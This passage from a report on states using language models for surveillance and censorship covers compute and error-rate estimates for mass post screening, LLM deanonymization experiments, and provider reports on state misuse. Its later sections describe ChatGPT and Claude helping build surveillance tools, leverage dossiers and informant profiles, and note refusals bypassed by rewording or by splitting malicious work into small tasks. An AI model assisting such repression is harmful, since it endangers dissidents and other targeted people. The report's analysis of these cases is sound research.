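| Russian traffic filter | Signs of VPN use in network traffic | "Russian-made", not named | Unknown | Filter confirmed; language model possible |
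| US border agency's tool | Social media and other public sources | NexisXplore product, model not named | Unknown | Confirmed |
| ICE tip line | Tips from the public | "Commercially available" models through Palantir | Unknown | Confirmed |
| ICE address extraction | Criminal records and warrants | "Commercially available" models through Palantir | Unknown | Confirmed |
| Egyptian monitoring | Posts and messages on six platforms | None named | Unknown | Reported |

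### What courts, disclosure and the press changed

Legal protection can differ greatly even under one government. Israel controls the telephone network in the occupied territories and has long intercepted calls there. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* reproduces a report that a newer system stores the calls of a much larger group of ordinary civilians. The army can record people without first suspecting them of anything.

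Under administrative detention, the Israeli military can hold a Palestinian in the West Bank for six months at a time without charge or trial, on evidence it does not disclose. Several of +972 Magazine's sources said that a vague suspicion is often enough. Because detainees can't see the evidence, they have no way to point out that software mistranslated a phone call.

Teachers inside Israel have more ways to object. *Israel is secretly surveilling its teachers. No prizes for guessing which ones* (Gertel, 2026) describes how the Education Ministry secretly collects teachers' social media posts. After a freedom-of-information request, the ministry admitted it had examined 157 teachers between 2023 and 2025, 118 of them Arab. In May 2026, it summoned one Arab teacher to a hearing over Facebook posts. The hearing was cancelled after the teacher's lawyer asked who had translated the posts from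 Arabic and who had decided they were incitement.

Gertel does not mention AI, but a lawyer would need to ask those questions if a language model had done the translating. The law did not end the monitoring, and at the end of July two civil-rights groups asked Israel's High Court to stop it.

The Guardian and its partners reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200 was storing intercepted calls on Azure, with much of the data apparently in the Netherlands and Ireland. Both countries apply the European Union's data-protection law, but the reporting led Microsoft to act. According to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* (2025), the company found that the unit had broken its terms of service and cut off its access to some cloud services in September. Microsoft could not have cut off an open-weight model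 running on the army's own servers.

In the United States, officers generally don't need a warrant to read public posts, so the main safeguards apply after the posts have been read. Federal rules give extra protection when an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counts 35 law-enforcement uses that DHS put in this "high-impact" class, including the border agency's social media tool. The tool has an appeal process, but it is of little use to travellers who don't know that the tool flagged them. DHS listed the tool's pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and independent review as still "in progress" although officers were already using it.

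DHS does not class ICE's tip sorting as high-impact, even though the model affects which accusations staff read first. DHS has treated other tools as harmless to people's rights because a human reviews the output. Just Security has criticised this reasoning because people readily defer to machines. Officers who want to check the output may also lack the information to do so. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that only 16 percent of the department's contracted AI projects reported how well their models performed.

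Secrecy can also prevent people from challenging a system effectively in court. ICE uses risk scores that seem to involve AI when deciding whether to release people from detention. Tech Policy Press' *Five findings from an analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security* reports that DHS tells neither the detainee nor their lawyer the score. The American systems are easier to study than the Israeli or Russian ones because of disclosure, but unfinished safeguards have still delayed their use.

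Russian law offers even less protection. The first draft of the country's AI law, in March 2026, covered individuals' rights. By June, legislators had replaced it with a narrower bill, which took effect in September and mainly supports and controls the companies that develop large models. To gain official status as "sovereign" or "national", a model must conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". According to the newspaper Vedomosti, the FSB, Russia's security service, is helping to draft the rules for that test. Roskomnadzor had put the traffic filter into service by November, even though Forbes Russia had reported the plan early in 2026.

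## How much computing does mass reading of text take, and how often is it wrong?

A small language model can read every post on a large platform with at most a few dozen chips, if its answers are short. It will also flag a great many harmless posts, because the posts a censor is looking for are rare.

This formula gives the number of chips:

chips needed = (posts per day × tokens per post) ÷ (tokens per second per chip × 86,400 × share of time in use)

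A token is the unit of text a model processes, about three quarters of a word in English. Suppose a platform carries 100 million posts a day and each takes 500 tokens, including the censor's instructions. The model would have to process 50 billion tokens a day, or about 579,000 a second. If each chip handles 20,000 tokens a second, the job would take 29 chips running constantly, or 58 running half the time.

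### Measured speeds

The figure of 20,000 is an assumption, and real chips do better. In 2025 the software company Red Hat ran Llama 3.1 8B, the small Meta model named in the Qianyue code, on one Nvidia H100 chip for an industry benchmark called MLPerf. The model summarised news articles averaging 778 tokens in about 73 tokens each. It wrote 5,777 tokens a second, or about 79 summaries a second. The imaginary platform produces 1,157 posts a second, so 15 H100s could read them all even if each post took as much computing as summarising a news article.

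Newer chips are much faster. The cloud company Lambda reported 160,403 tokens a second for the same model on eight Nvidia B200s in April 2026, and at that speed five B200s would be enough. *Performance metrics across hardware, software, and model configurations*, a vendor's list of benchmark results, lists Qwen3-8B as reading about 42,500 tokens a second on an A100, a chip from 2020. Fourteen A100s could read the platform's posts if the answers were short.

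According to MLCommons, the organisation behind MLPerf, a language model first processes the whole input, then generates its answer one token at a time. The second phase is slow, so a censor who wants a one-word verdict needs far less hardware than one who wants a paragraph of explanation.

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) measured the computing needed for a job much like mass censorship. The company Essential AI sorted 23.6 billion web documents, or 24 trillion tokens, by subject, type and quality. It had a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters label a sample, then used those labels to fine-tune a Qwen model with half a billion. The small model labelled the whole collection in about a week on 512 AMD chips. At 50 billion tokens a day, the imaginary platform's model would take 480 days to process the same amount of text.

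The company also measured how many documents one chip could label per second under different arrangements. The last column converts its results into the number of chips needed to label 100 million documents a day, assuming the chips are never idle. The web documents averaged about 1,000 tokens, so shorter posts would generally need fewer chips.

| Model | Instructions | Answer | Documents per second per chip | Chips needed |
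|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Full | Long | 0.54 | 2,144 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Full | Long (791 tokens on average) | 1.40 | 827 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | Short (51 tokens) | 6.30 | 184 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Full | Long | 5.07 | 229 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Full | Short | 50.91 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | None | Short | 70.28 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | None | Category scores, no written answer | 189.23 | 7 |

Replacing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 0.5-billion-parameter one made the work only 3.6 times faster. Shortening the smaller model's answers made it a further ten times faster.

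The software can process the instructions once, store the result and reuse it for every document, which reduces the computing needed. If 400 of the 500 tokens per post are instructions, reuse leaves 100 new tokens, and the load falls from 579,000 to about 116,000 tokens a second. The actual saving is smaller because the model still has to use the stored instructions each time. Essential AI fine-tuned its small model to work without instructions, which made it another 1.4 times faster, but a censor who did the same would have to retrain the model whenever the policy changed.

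A larger model is also affordable. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* measured 8,973 tokens a second per chip for OpenAI's larger open-weight model, counting both input and output. At that speed, the platform would need 65 H100s, which would rent for about $1,800 a day. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* reports 44,489 tokens a second per chip on B200s, so the platform would need about 13 of those.

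Long reasoning takes more computing. A model that wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each post would have to produce nearly 1.2 million tokens a second. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that Nvidia got about 2.49 million a second from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, on 288 of its newest chips. At that rate, about 134 of those chips could reason about every post on the platform.

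These figures are best cases, because companies tune their systems for benchmarks and traffic on a real platform rises and falls during the day, though a censor who can wait a few hours can even out the load. Images also slow processing. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), the open-weight model gemma4 processed 49 posts a minute when given posts with pictures and a policy of about 3,000 words. A platform would need about 1,400 copies of that set-up. For text alone, even a system ten times less efficient than Red Hat's would need only 150 H100s, which is a small quantity for chip controls to stop.

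### How many flags are wrong

Suppose that 0.1 percent of the 100 million posts are ones the censor wants to find, and that a model catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It flags 90,000 of the 100,000 targets and 1,998,000 harmless posts, or 2,088,000 posts in all. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 4.3 percent. If a reviewer can check 1,000 posts a day, the platform needs 2,088 reviewers working each day to check every flag.

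A platform can cut that number by having a second model check the flags. Suppose the checker keeps 95 percent of the correct flags and only 5 percent of the wrong ones. That leaves 185,400 flagged posts for 186 reviewers, with a precision of 46 percent. The platform would then miss 14,500 forbidden posts instead of 10,000. The checker can be large and slow, because it reads only about one post in 48. At the speed Nvidia reported for DeepSeek-R1, three chips could write 1,000 tokens of reasoning about every flagged post.

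The assumed error rate of 2 percent is realistic for ordinary moderation. Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky by hand under the site's rules and found that 2.7 percent broke them. Gemma4 caught 67 percent of the violations, and 42 percent of the posts it flagged were violations. Another open-weight model, qwen3.5, caught 62 percent, and 44 percent of the posts it flagged were violations. These figures imply that Gemma4 wrongly flagged about 2.6 percent of the posts that broke no rules, and qwen3.5 about 2.2 percent. The same calculation gives 1.5 percent for a closed model from Google and 3.6 percent for one from OpenAI. The catch rates are rough because only about 27 posts broke the rules.

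Nearly all of the difference between 42 percent precision and 4.3 percent comes from how common the targets were. If gemma4 made errors at the same rates on a platform where one post in 1,000 was forbidden, its precision would fall to about 2.5 percent.

Models that received only the names and short definitions of Bluesky's categories flagged roughly twice as many posts as models that also received detailed rules and exceptions. Censorship laws tend to be vague about what counts as an offense such as harming the national image, so a model working from their wording would probably flag too much. A ready-made guard model might not help. Meta designed the original Llama Guard to follow whatever categories it received, but the version in the Bluesky test did much worse than the general model it was built from, even when given the full policy.

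Some small models have error rates far above 2 percent on difficult material. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several models on the same items from seven safety tests, about half of them harmless. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85 percent of the harmless items. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10 percent of them but missed 54 percent of the harmful ones. Many of the items were chosen to be confusing, so these rates would be lower on ordinary posts. Still, the model that needs so little computing to read the platform in the benchmark may classify posts poorly. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason before answering flagged 16.5 percent of the harmless items and missed 21 percent of the harmful ones, so spending more computing on reasoning can reduce false alarms.

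Most tests on Chinese censorship use older technology. *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (2024) trained a small network to reproduce the decisions of Baidu's content-review software on 28,386 Weibo posts about COVID, with 87 percent accuracy. The phrase "Wuhan virus" appeared in nearly a quarter of the posts the software flagged, which made the task easier. *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (Ze, Hu and Prodani, 2025) predicted which Weibo posts would be censored and got its best results by fine-tuning BERT, a language model from 2018. Neither result shows how often a current model would wrongly flag posts from an ordinary day on Weibo.

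Error rates can also rise when a government most needs the system. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes research by the political scientist Eddie Yang, who found that past repression reduced a censorship model's accuracy more in a crisis, when people start to write what they really think. A model that works from a written policy should lose less accuracy.

### When two models make the same mistake

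The checker's 46 percent depends on its errors being independent of the first model's. If one model misreads a sarcastic remark about noodles, the other may well misread it too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions and found that two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models also had more errors in common. A censor who uses two highly accurate models will therefore catch fewer errors than if the models' errors were independent.

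A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so on about 14 percent the vote was wrong even though some model had the correct answer.

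Exam questions are not social media posts, so these studies can't predict how many false flags a checker would repeat. The effect on the platform could be large, though:

| Arrangement | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 90,000 | 1,998,000 | 4.3% | 2,088 |
| Checker keeps 5% of wrong flags | 85,500 | 99,900 | 46% | 186 |
| Checker keeps 20% of wrong flags | 85,500 | 399,600 | 18% | 486 |
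| Checker keeps 50% of wrong flags | 85,500 | 999,000 | 7.9% | 1,085 |

A checker would probably be more useful if it had information the first model lacked, such as the author's earlier posts or the conversation around the remark. Sending it only the posts to which the first model gave low confidence scores is less reliable, because a model can give a wrong answer a high score. All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident. A simple statistical correction made their confidence scores more realistic but changed none of their verdicts.

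*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that no amount of computing can overcome the rarity of dissent. In its example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people for ten real threats and flags about 10,000 innocent people. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on an error rate that better models could reduce. If the imaginary platform's model wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 harmless posts, 90 percent of its flags would be correct.

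Reaching that rate would be hard, partly because people don't agree on which posts are harmless. The Bluesky researchers agreed with one another well but far from perfectly, even though they were applying published rules. When the line between criticism and subversion depends on an official's mood, a model can't be right 9,999 times out of 10,000 because there is no fixed standard for a right answer.

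### Why a censor can accept errors that a court should not

Suppose that leaving up a forbidden post costs a platform 100 times as much as deleting a harmless one. The platform would then keep its costs lowest by deleting any post with more than about a 1 percent chance of being forbidden. The first model's flags are right 4.3 percent of the time, so the platform could delete all 2,088,000 flagged posts without hiring reviewers. It would lose about 2 percent of its traffic, and most of the people who wrote the posts would have little way to complain.

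A court, by contrast, should treat punishing the innocent as the worse error. An old legal maxim holds that letting ten guilty people go free is better than punishing one innocent person. Taken literally, this means a court should be at least 91 percent sure of guilt before punishing anyone. Even with an independent checker, more than half the flagged posts are harmless, so a flag could at most be a reason to look further.

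EU countries use a system of this kind to screen airline passengers' booking data automatically for possible terrorists and serious criminals. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* notes that, by the European Commission's own assessment, five out of six people it flagged were false matches. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice allowed the screening to continue within limits. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains that officials must check each match by hand against clear and objective criteria, and that the people affected must be able to learn enough to decide whether to go to court.

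A censorship reviewer who checks 1,000 posts in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, which is enough time to read a post but not to find out what its author meant.

Anastasopoulos and Lian think that false alarms eventually hurt a regime as well. Their main example is China's Health Code, a phone app that labelled people green, yellow or red during the pandemic. It confined some people to their homes without a clear explanation, and anger over such controls fed the protests of November 2022. The comparison works better for policing than for deleting posts, because people notice when they can't leave home but may never notice that nobody saw their post. One of the worst Health Code scandals also involved deliberate misuse rather than error. Officials in Henan reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest.

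How much a wrong flag harms someone depends on what happens next. Losing one post is a small harm, but some Chinese products add violations to an account's risk score, and in the West Bank, according to +972 Magazine's sources, a flag can lead to an arrest. Errors don't fall at random, and are likely to fall repeatedly on people who write about sensitive subjects, use dialect or like irony. Even if errors were random, the first model would almost certainly wrongly flag someone who posted once a day at least once a year, and that person would have about a 31 percent chance of being wrongly flagged in that year even after an independent check.

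### Identifying the person behind the text

Profiling differs from sorting posts by content because its aim is to work out who wrote them, and it may draw on hundreds of harmless posts. A mention of a tram line, a complaint about a hospital shift and a reference to a school reunion break no rule, but together they may identify a nurse in a particular city. *Position* (2025) warns that language models can infer a person's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation, and reports that only 5.8 percent of the research it surveyed deals with this kind of threat.

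*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiments on identifying authors. The researchers studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent that could search the web then tried to identify the person from the summary. It named 226 people correctly, or 67 percent, and 25 wrongly. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

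To test this on a larger scale, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The work had four steps:

1. A language model turned each person's posts into a short biography.
2. Software converted the biographies into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts are similar, and found the 100 closest accounts for each profile.
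3. A cheap language model chose the best candidate, and a stronger one compared it with the profile in detail.
4. The stronger model gave a confidence score, and the system made no guess if the score was too low.

With the cutoff set so that 99 percent of guesses were right, the system found 45.1 percent of the accounts. An older method that compared fixed traits, such as employers, cities and programming languages, found 0.1 percent.

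People who write more are easier to match. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match them. At 90 percent precision, they matched 3.1 percent of users who mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48.1 percent of those who mentioned ten or more. When they compared comments written before and after a one-year gap, they could match about a third of users at 99 percent precision.

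These success rates are probably too high for dissidents. People who link to their own LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and the two halves of one Reddit account are more alike than a public account and a secret one. The experiments also mostly assumed that the right person was somewhere in the pool. When most accounts have no match, wrong guesses pile up just as false flags do. The researchers give the formula

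precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of accounts that have a match, T is the share of those that the system identifies correctly, M is the share of those that it matches to the wrong person, and F is the share of accounts without a match for which it names somebody anyway.

An investigator can raise the cutoff and act only on the clearest cases, whereas a censor wants to catch nearly everything. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system could still find 9 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision. Among 10 million accounts, that would mean about 90 correct names and 10 wrong ones.

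That estimate is uncertain, and the researchers acknowledge that such results vary a lot when matches are rare. They tested 5,000 accounts that had no match. Even if the system had wrongly named none of them, its true error rate could be as high as about six in 10,000, which would produce some 6,000 wrong names among 10 million accounts. Police who trusted the 90 percent figure could question thousands of wrongly identified people.

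These experiments used GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and versions of Gemini 3, which are all closed models, so the results don't show how well an open-weight model would do. A current open-weight model could probably do much the same, because the individual steps are ordinary summarising, searching and comparing, and the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the closed ones in early 2026. There is no documented case of a government identifying authors this way with an open-weight model, so this use counts as *possible*.

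Governments would also have less need at home than abroad to identify pseudonymous users from their posts. Police who can order a platform to hand over a user's phone number have no reason to guess the user's name from their taste in films. They can't give that order to Reddit or X, where exiles write under pseudonyms.

Cost also limits this kind of search. Sorting a post with gpt-oss-120b costs about two thousandths of a cent, while the web-searching agent cost at least $1 per person. Running the agent on the author of every post still flagged after the independent check would cost between $185,000 and $742,000 a day, and more than half of those authors would have written nothing forbidden. An agency would do better to use the agent only on a short list of accounts it already cares about.

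## What happened when state users asked closed models for help?

ChatGPT and Claude refused some requests from police and intelligence users and carried out many others, in at least one case after the user had reworded a refused request. OpenAI and Anthropic closed the users' accounts when they noticed the activity. Neither refusals nor bans necessarily stopped the work. A Chinese smear campaign apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. Anthropic could ban the consultant who had used Claude to build a new surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but it could not switch the system off because it runs on a local model.

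Nearly all the evidence comes from the two companies, which could read what the users typed.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's first female prime minister. Takaichi had publicly criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the user to Chinese law enforcement.

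The user already had an outline with six parts. Operators would post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi. They would use fake email accounts to pose as foreign residents and complain to Japanese politicians about her position on immigration. They would also stir up anger about the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, and draw attention to American tariffs so that people would think less about China. Finally, they would post positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

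ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped asking. About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the six topics, leaving out Inner Mongolia, and claimed that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support.

The refusal seems to have hindered the operators very little. They had most of a plan before they asked, and they either did without advice or got it elsewhere. OpenAI does not identify any model that replaced ChatGPT.

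OpenAI also checked for a hashtag mentioned in the status report, which meant "right-wing symbiont". It found small numbers of posts with the hashtag on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October. The posts included memes that linked Takaichi to the far right or criticised the effects of tariffs on Japanese farming. Many of the accounts were new. In November, a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag appeared with the same memes, and one YouTube channel used both versions. None of this material seemed to come from OpenAI's models, although one Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated.

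Hardly anyone saw the posts. By 28 November, no video on the YouTube channel had more than four views. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and the tweets typically had no likes or replies. OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign, since by the user's count the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. Those removals probably limited the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

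### "Cyber special operations"

The user called this kind of work "cyber special operations" and mainly used ChatGPT to edit regular status reports about it. One report claimed that 300 operators in the user's province were working on Chinese and foreign platforms. Others mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces. The operators claimed to have used thousands of accounts and more than 300 foreign platforms.

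By the state users' own figures, few of the posts drew much engagement. In one update, they reported over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3 percent) got more than 300 shares or comments.

Unlike propaganda, harassment can work even if only the victim sees it. The user listed more than 100 tactics, many of which targeted individual dissidents. Operators claimed to have spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive. They also claimed to have provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about Hui's replies. According to the reports, some dissidents posted less or gave up entirely.

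OpenAI could match several of these claims to public evidence. Voice of America had reported that false claims of Jie's death spread in August 2023, and OpenAI found an X account that had posted an obituary that month. In November 2025, X was restricting Hui's account, and a search for Hui's name brought up imitations of the account instead. The user also described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. Its name matched that of a site OpenAI had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese propaganda network.

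OpenAI could neither prove nor disprove other claims, because they left no evidence that an outsider could find. The user wrote that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, and that they had sent a platform forged papers from an American county court. The user was writing status reports and so had a reason to make the work sound successful, although the reports also recorded some poor results.

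The reports also describe teams using AI, mostly open-weight models on their own machines, to monitor and profile people, translate, write posts and keep internal records. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, as well as YOLOv8, which detects objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this, so the use of these models is *reported*, and an experiment may not have led to routine use. Still, the claim is more relevant to political repression than most Chinese police announcements about DeepSeek, because it comes from someone describing a campaign against dissidents. Like the Qianyue code, it came to light only because a user pasted internal work into ChatGPT.

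OpenAI does not explain why an official sent confidential reports to an American company when colleagues had local models. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote better prose, or the official found it convenient.

### The accounts OpenAI banned in June 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI described two more groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to people in China. The users wrote in Chinese. They used VPNs because OpenAI does not offer its service in China.

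The first group was probably a social media team at a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the team asked ChatGPT for insults to post at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, whose X account shares protest footage and censored news. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li, but it wrote comments, in the voices of ordinary Americans, that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. It also did clerical work, such as extracting usernames and formatting data for spreadsheets.

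A comment about an electricity bill is much harder for a model to refuse than an insult. Many Americans do blame data centres for their bills, and the team attached links to genuine news stories. The Chinese operators broke OpenAI's rules by pretending to be Americans, which a model can't detect from a single comment.

The second group wrote in the vocabulary of China's public security system, though OpenAI could not establish who they worked for. Besides political cartoons and comments, they requested a concept for an AI system that would monitor the social media activity of "key persons", a police term for people on watchlists. The system would automatically collect "harmful" posts, download videos for analysis and send warnings to officials. ChatGPT gave no ideas for collecting data, but it wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing it, most of which a competent programmer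 would already have known.

OpenAI found that most of each group's posts drew little or no public reaction, and rated both groups at the lowest of six levels on a scale for influence operations. It also said it was ironic that Chinese operators had used American AI to criticise American AI, and could not determine why they had done so.

### What Claude did for security agencies

Anthropic found users who relied on its model far more heavily. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July. They were run from China, Iran and West Africa, and by a commercial vendor. The users worked with Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not Anthropic's more powerful Fable and Mythos models.

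One group of accounts used Claude for intelligence work on religion, which Anthropic believes was done for the Chinese state. The targets included Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations, and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. An operator gave Claude a template and source material in several languages. Claude translated and summarised the material, then filled in the template with each person's China-related activities, any scandals, and their *zhuashou* ("handle"), something officials could use as leverage. Anthropic says a unit that once had many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office, which was producing thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant.

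Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case, although the operator did little to hide the purpose, telling Claude to write from "China's standpoint" and to describe Falun Gong as an "evil cult". The operator needed little beyond translation and summarising, which are among the most common uses of language models.

Another Chinese operation used Claude to monitor public opinion. Anthropic assesses with medium confidence that a contractor with government clients ran it. Each day, the system processed from 15 to more than 30 foreign news articles, scored them by political sensitivity and turned them into briefings for officials. It replaced "Taiwan government" with "Taiwan authorities" and put phrases such as "human rights violations" in scare quotes. Some briefings recommended action that only a state could take.

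The leaked Chinese dataset seemed intended to prepare a language model for similar work, but this system was already producing regular briefings. Its model was closed, so this is not a documented use of open weights. But the contractor would have had little trouble switching, because a small open-weight model could process thirty articles a day on one good computer.

### Requests that Claude refused

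Claude refused most reliably when users openly stated a harmful purpose. One Chinese-speaking user wanted to recruit informants who could get close to Uyghur armed units in Syria. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the user is a contractor for state security. The user had used other software to collect messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups. Claude turned these messages into profiles of people who might be vulnerable because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. It also drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, translated incoming replies and played an "expert" who checked whether the messages were convincing. It declined several requests for help with covert interrogation and creating fake personas on a large scale.

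The refusals covered the most severe requests, but the user got enough help to carry on a recruitment operation for several days without knowing Arabic. Some of the people profiled had relatives in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese police could threaten.

In another case, a student at a Chinese police academy asked Claude to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but when the student rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens and assigned them to categories such as close monitoring, coercive questioning and being stopped from petitioning the government. Anthropic linked the student to a municipal cyber police unit, which had used Claude to query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors.

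A local state security bureau in the same network met no resistance from Claude over many sessions. It used Claude to write daily briefings on overseas dissidents and asked for the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It also wrote a manual for its method, including a prompt that told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst for the state. Much of the manual would probably work with another model.

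Anthropic banned 16 accounts that belonged to two units associated with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Anthropic says Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but that its safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. One unit, in the city of Qom, had Claude build a Firefox extension disguised as a tool for finding prayer times. The unit finished the extension and used it to harvest the identities of users on major social networks. The other unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

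Another Iranian user was building malware and fake login pages to use against people inside Iran. Some of the pages falsely advertised software for getting around censorship, so they would have attracted people who wanted to avoid the state. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the user split the work into small tasks over several sessions. A login form looks like ordinary web development until someone connects it to a system for stealing passwords, and by then the model may no longer have the earlier requests in its context.

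The commercial vendor's case shows that a closed-model provider can catch an operation early. In June 2026, Anthropic banned the account of a user who was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. It traced the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked it to estimate each writer's location, demographic group and politics. The user was also stockpiling more than 255 fake accounts. The platform was still in a pilot phase, and Anthropic found no evidence that the vendor had used later stages, such as infiltrating private groups, against real targets.

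The table lists the requests and their results. "None reported" means the company does not describe a refusal, though one may have occurred.

| Case | What users asked for | What the model refused | What it gave | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takaichi campaign | A smear plan; later, editing of a status report | The plan | Editing of reports on similar operations | Account ban, but the campaign had apparently gone ahead |
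| Chinese contractor's social media team | Comments on US electricity prices; attacks on Li Ying | The attacks | Comments, images, clerical help | Account bans |
| Accounts using Chinese police vocabulary | Political comments; a monitoring system | None reported, but the answer left out data collection | Comments, cartoons, general advice on data storage | Account bans |
| Chinese religious-affairs office | Dossiers on religious figures | None reported | Translations, summaries, dossiers | Account bans |
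| Chinese public-opinion contractor | Daily briefings for officials | None reported | Scored and rewritten news | Account bans |
| Recruitment of informants in Syria | Profiles, messages, interrogation help, fake personas | Covert interrogation and mass-produced personas | Profiles, messages, live translation | Account bans |
| Chinese police academy student | A "stability maintenance" report | The first request | Guidance naming ten people, after rewording | Account ban |
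| Chinese state security bureau | Briefings on dissidents; details of protests | None reported | Briefings, profiles, a manual | Account ban, after many sessions |
| Two Iranian security units | Surveillance software, profiling, propaganda | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Many of the tools, including the browser extension | Account bans, after the extension was in use |
| Iranian malware developer | Malware and fake login pages | Nine in ten openly malicious requests | Parts requested separately | Account bans |
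| Commercial surveillance vendor | Profiles of social media users; fake personas | None reported | Sorted posts, briefings, personas' posts | Account ban during the pilot |
| Mali's intelligence service | Software for national surveillance | None reported | Most of the engineering | The ban ended Claude's part, but the system stayed in place |

In most of these cases, the companies know only that they closed the accounts. They can't see whether the office that lost access to Claude went back to human analysts, opened new accounts or downloaded Qwen.

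### Mali's local system

One Claude subscriber built much of Lakana 360, Mali's surveillance platform, which covers all three of the country's mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. The subscriber was probably an independent consultant in Bamako, the capital, working with the Agence Nationale de la Sécurité d'État, the state intelligence service.

According to Anthropic, the platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise someone's voice after they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption or VPNs, and infer that people are meeting in secret. It also checks people against the national biometric registry. When an officer enters a phone number, a language model writes an intelligence dossier on the number's user.

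Malian law requires a court order before the authorities can obtain some of these records. An early version of the dossier tool required a warrant, but Anthropic says the developer removed that requirement at the operator's request. A warrant control remained in the tool but was off by default. The platform could also keep the data indefinitely. Anthropic points out that Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures.

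Claude designed and wrote software, but language models on the intelligence service's own premises read the intercepted messages and wrote the dossiers. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's part in the engineering, but it states that the ban did not affect the system already in place.

Anthropic does not name the local models, so whether they are open-weight is unknown. They probably are, since an open-weight model would have been the easiest choice for an independent consultant, but a vendor could have supplied a private one. Anthropic's records are strong evidence that the consultant built the platform with Claude. But the deployment took place outside Anthropic's service, and Anthropic is the only source for it, so the use of a local language model is *reported*.

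Despite those gaps, this is the strongest evidence that a state other than China uses a local language model to watch its own population, because both the agency and the purpose are clear.

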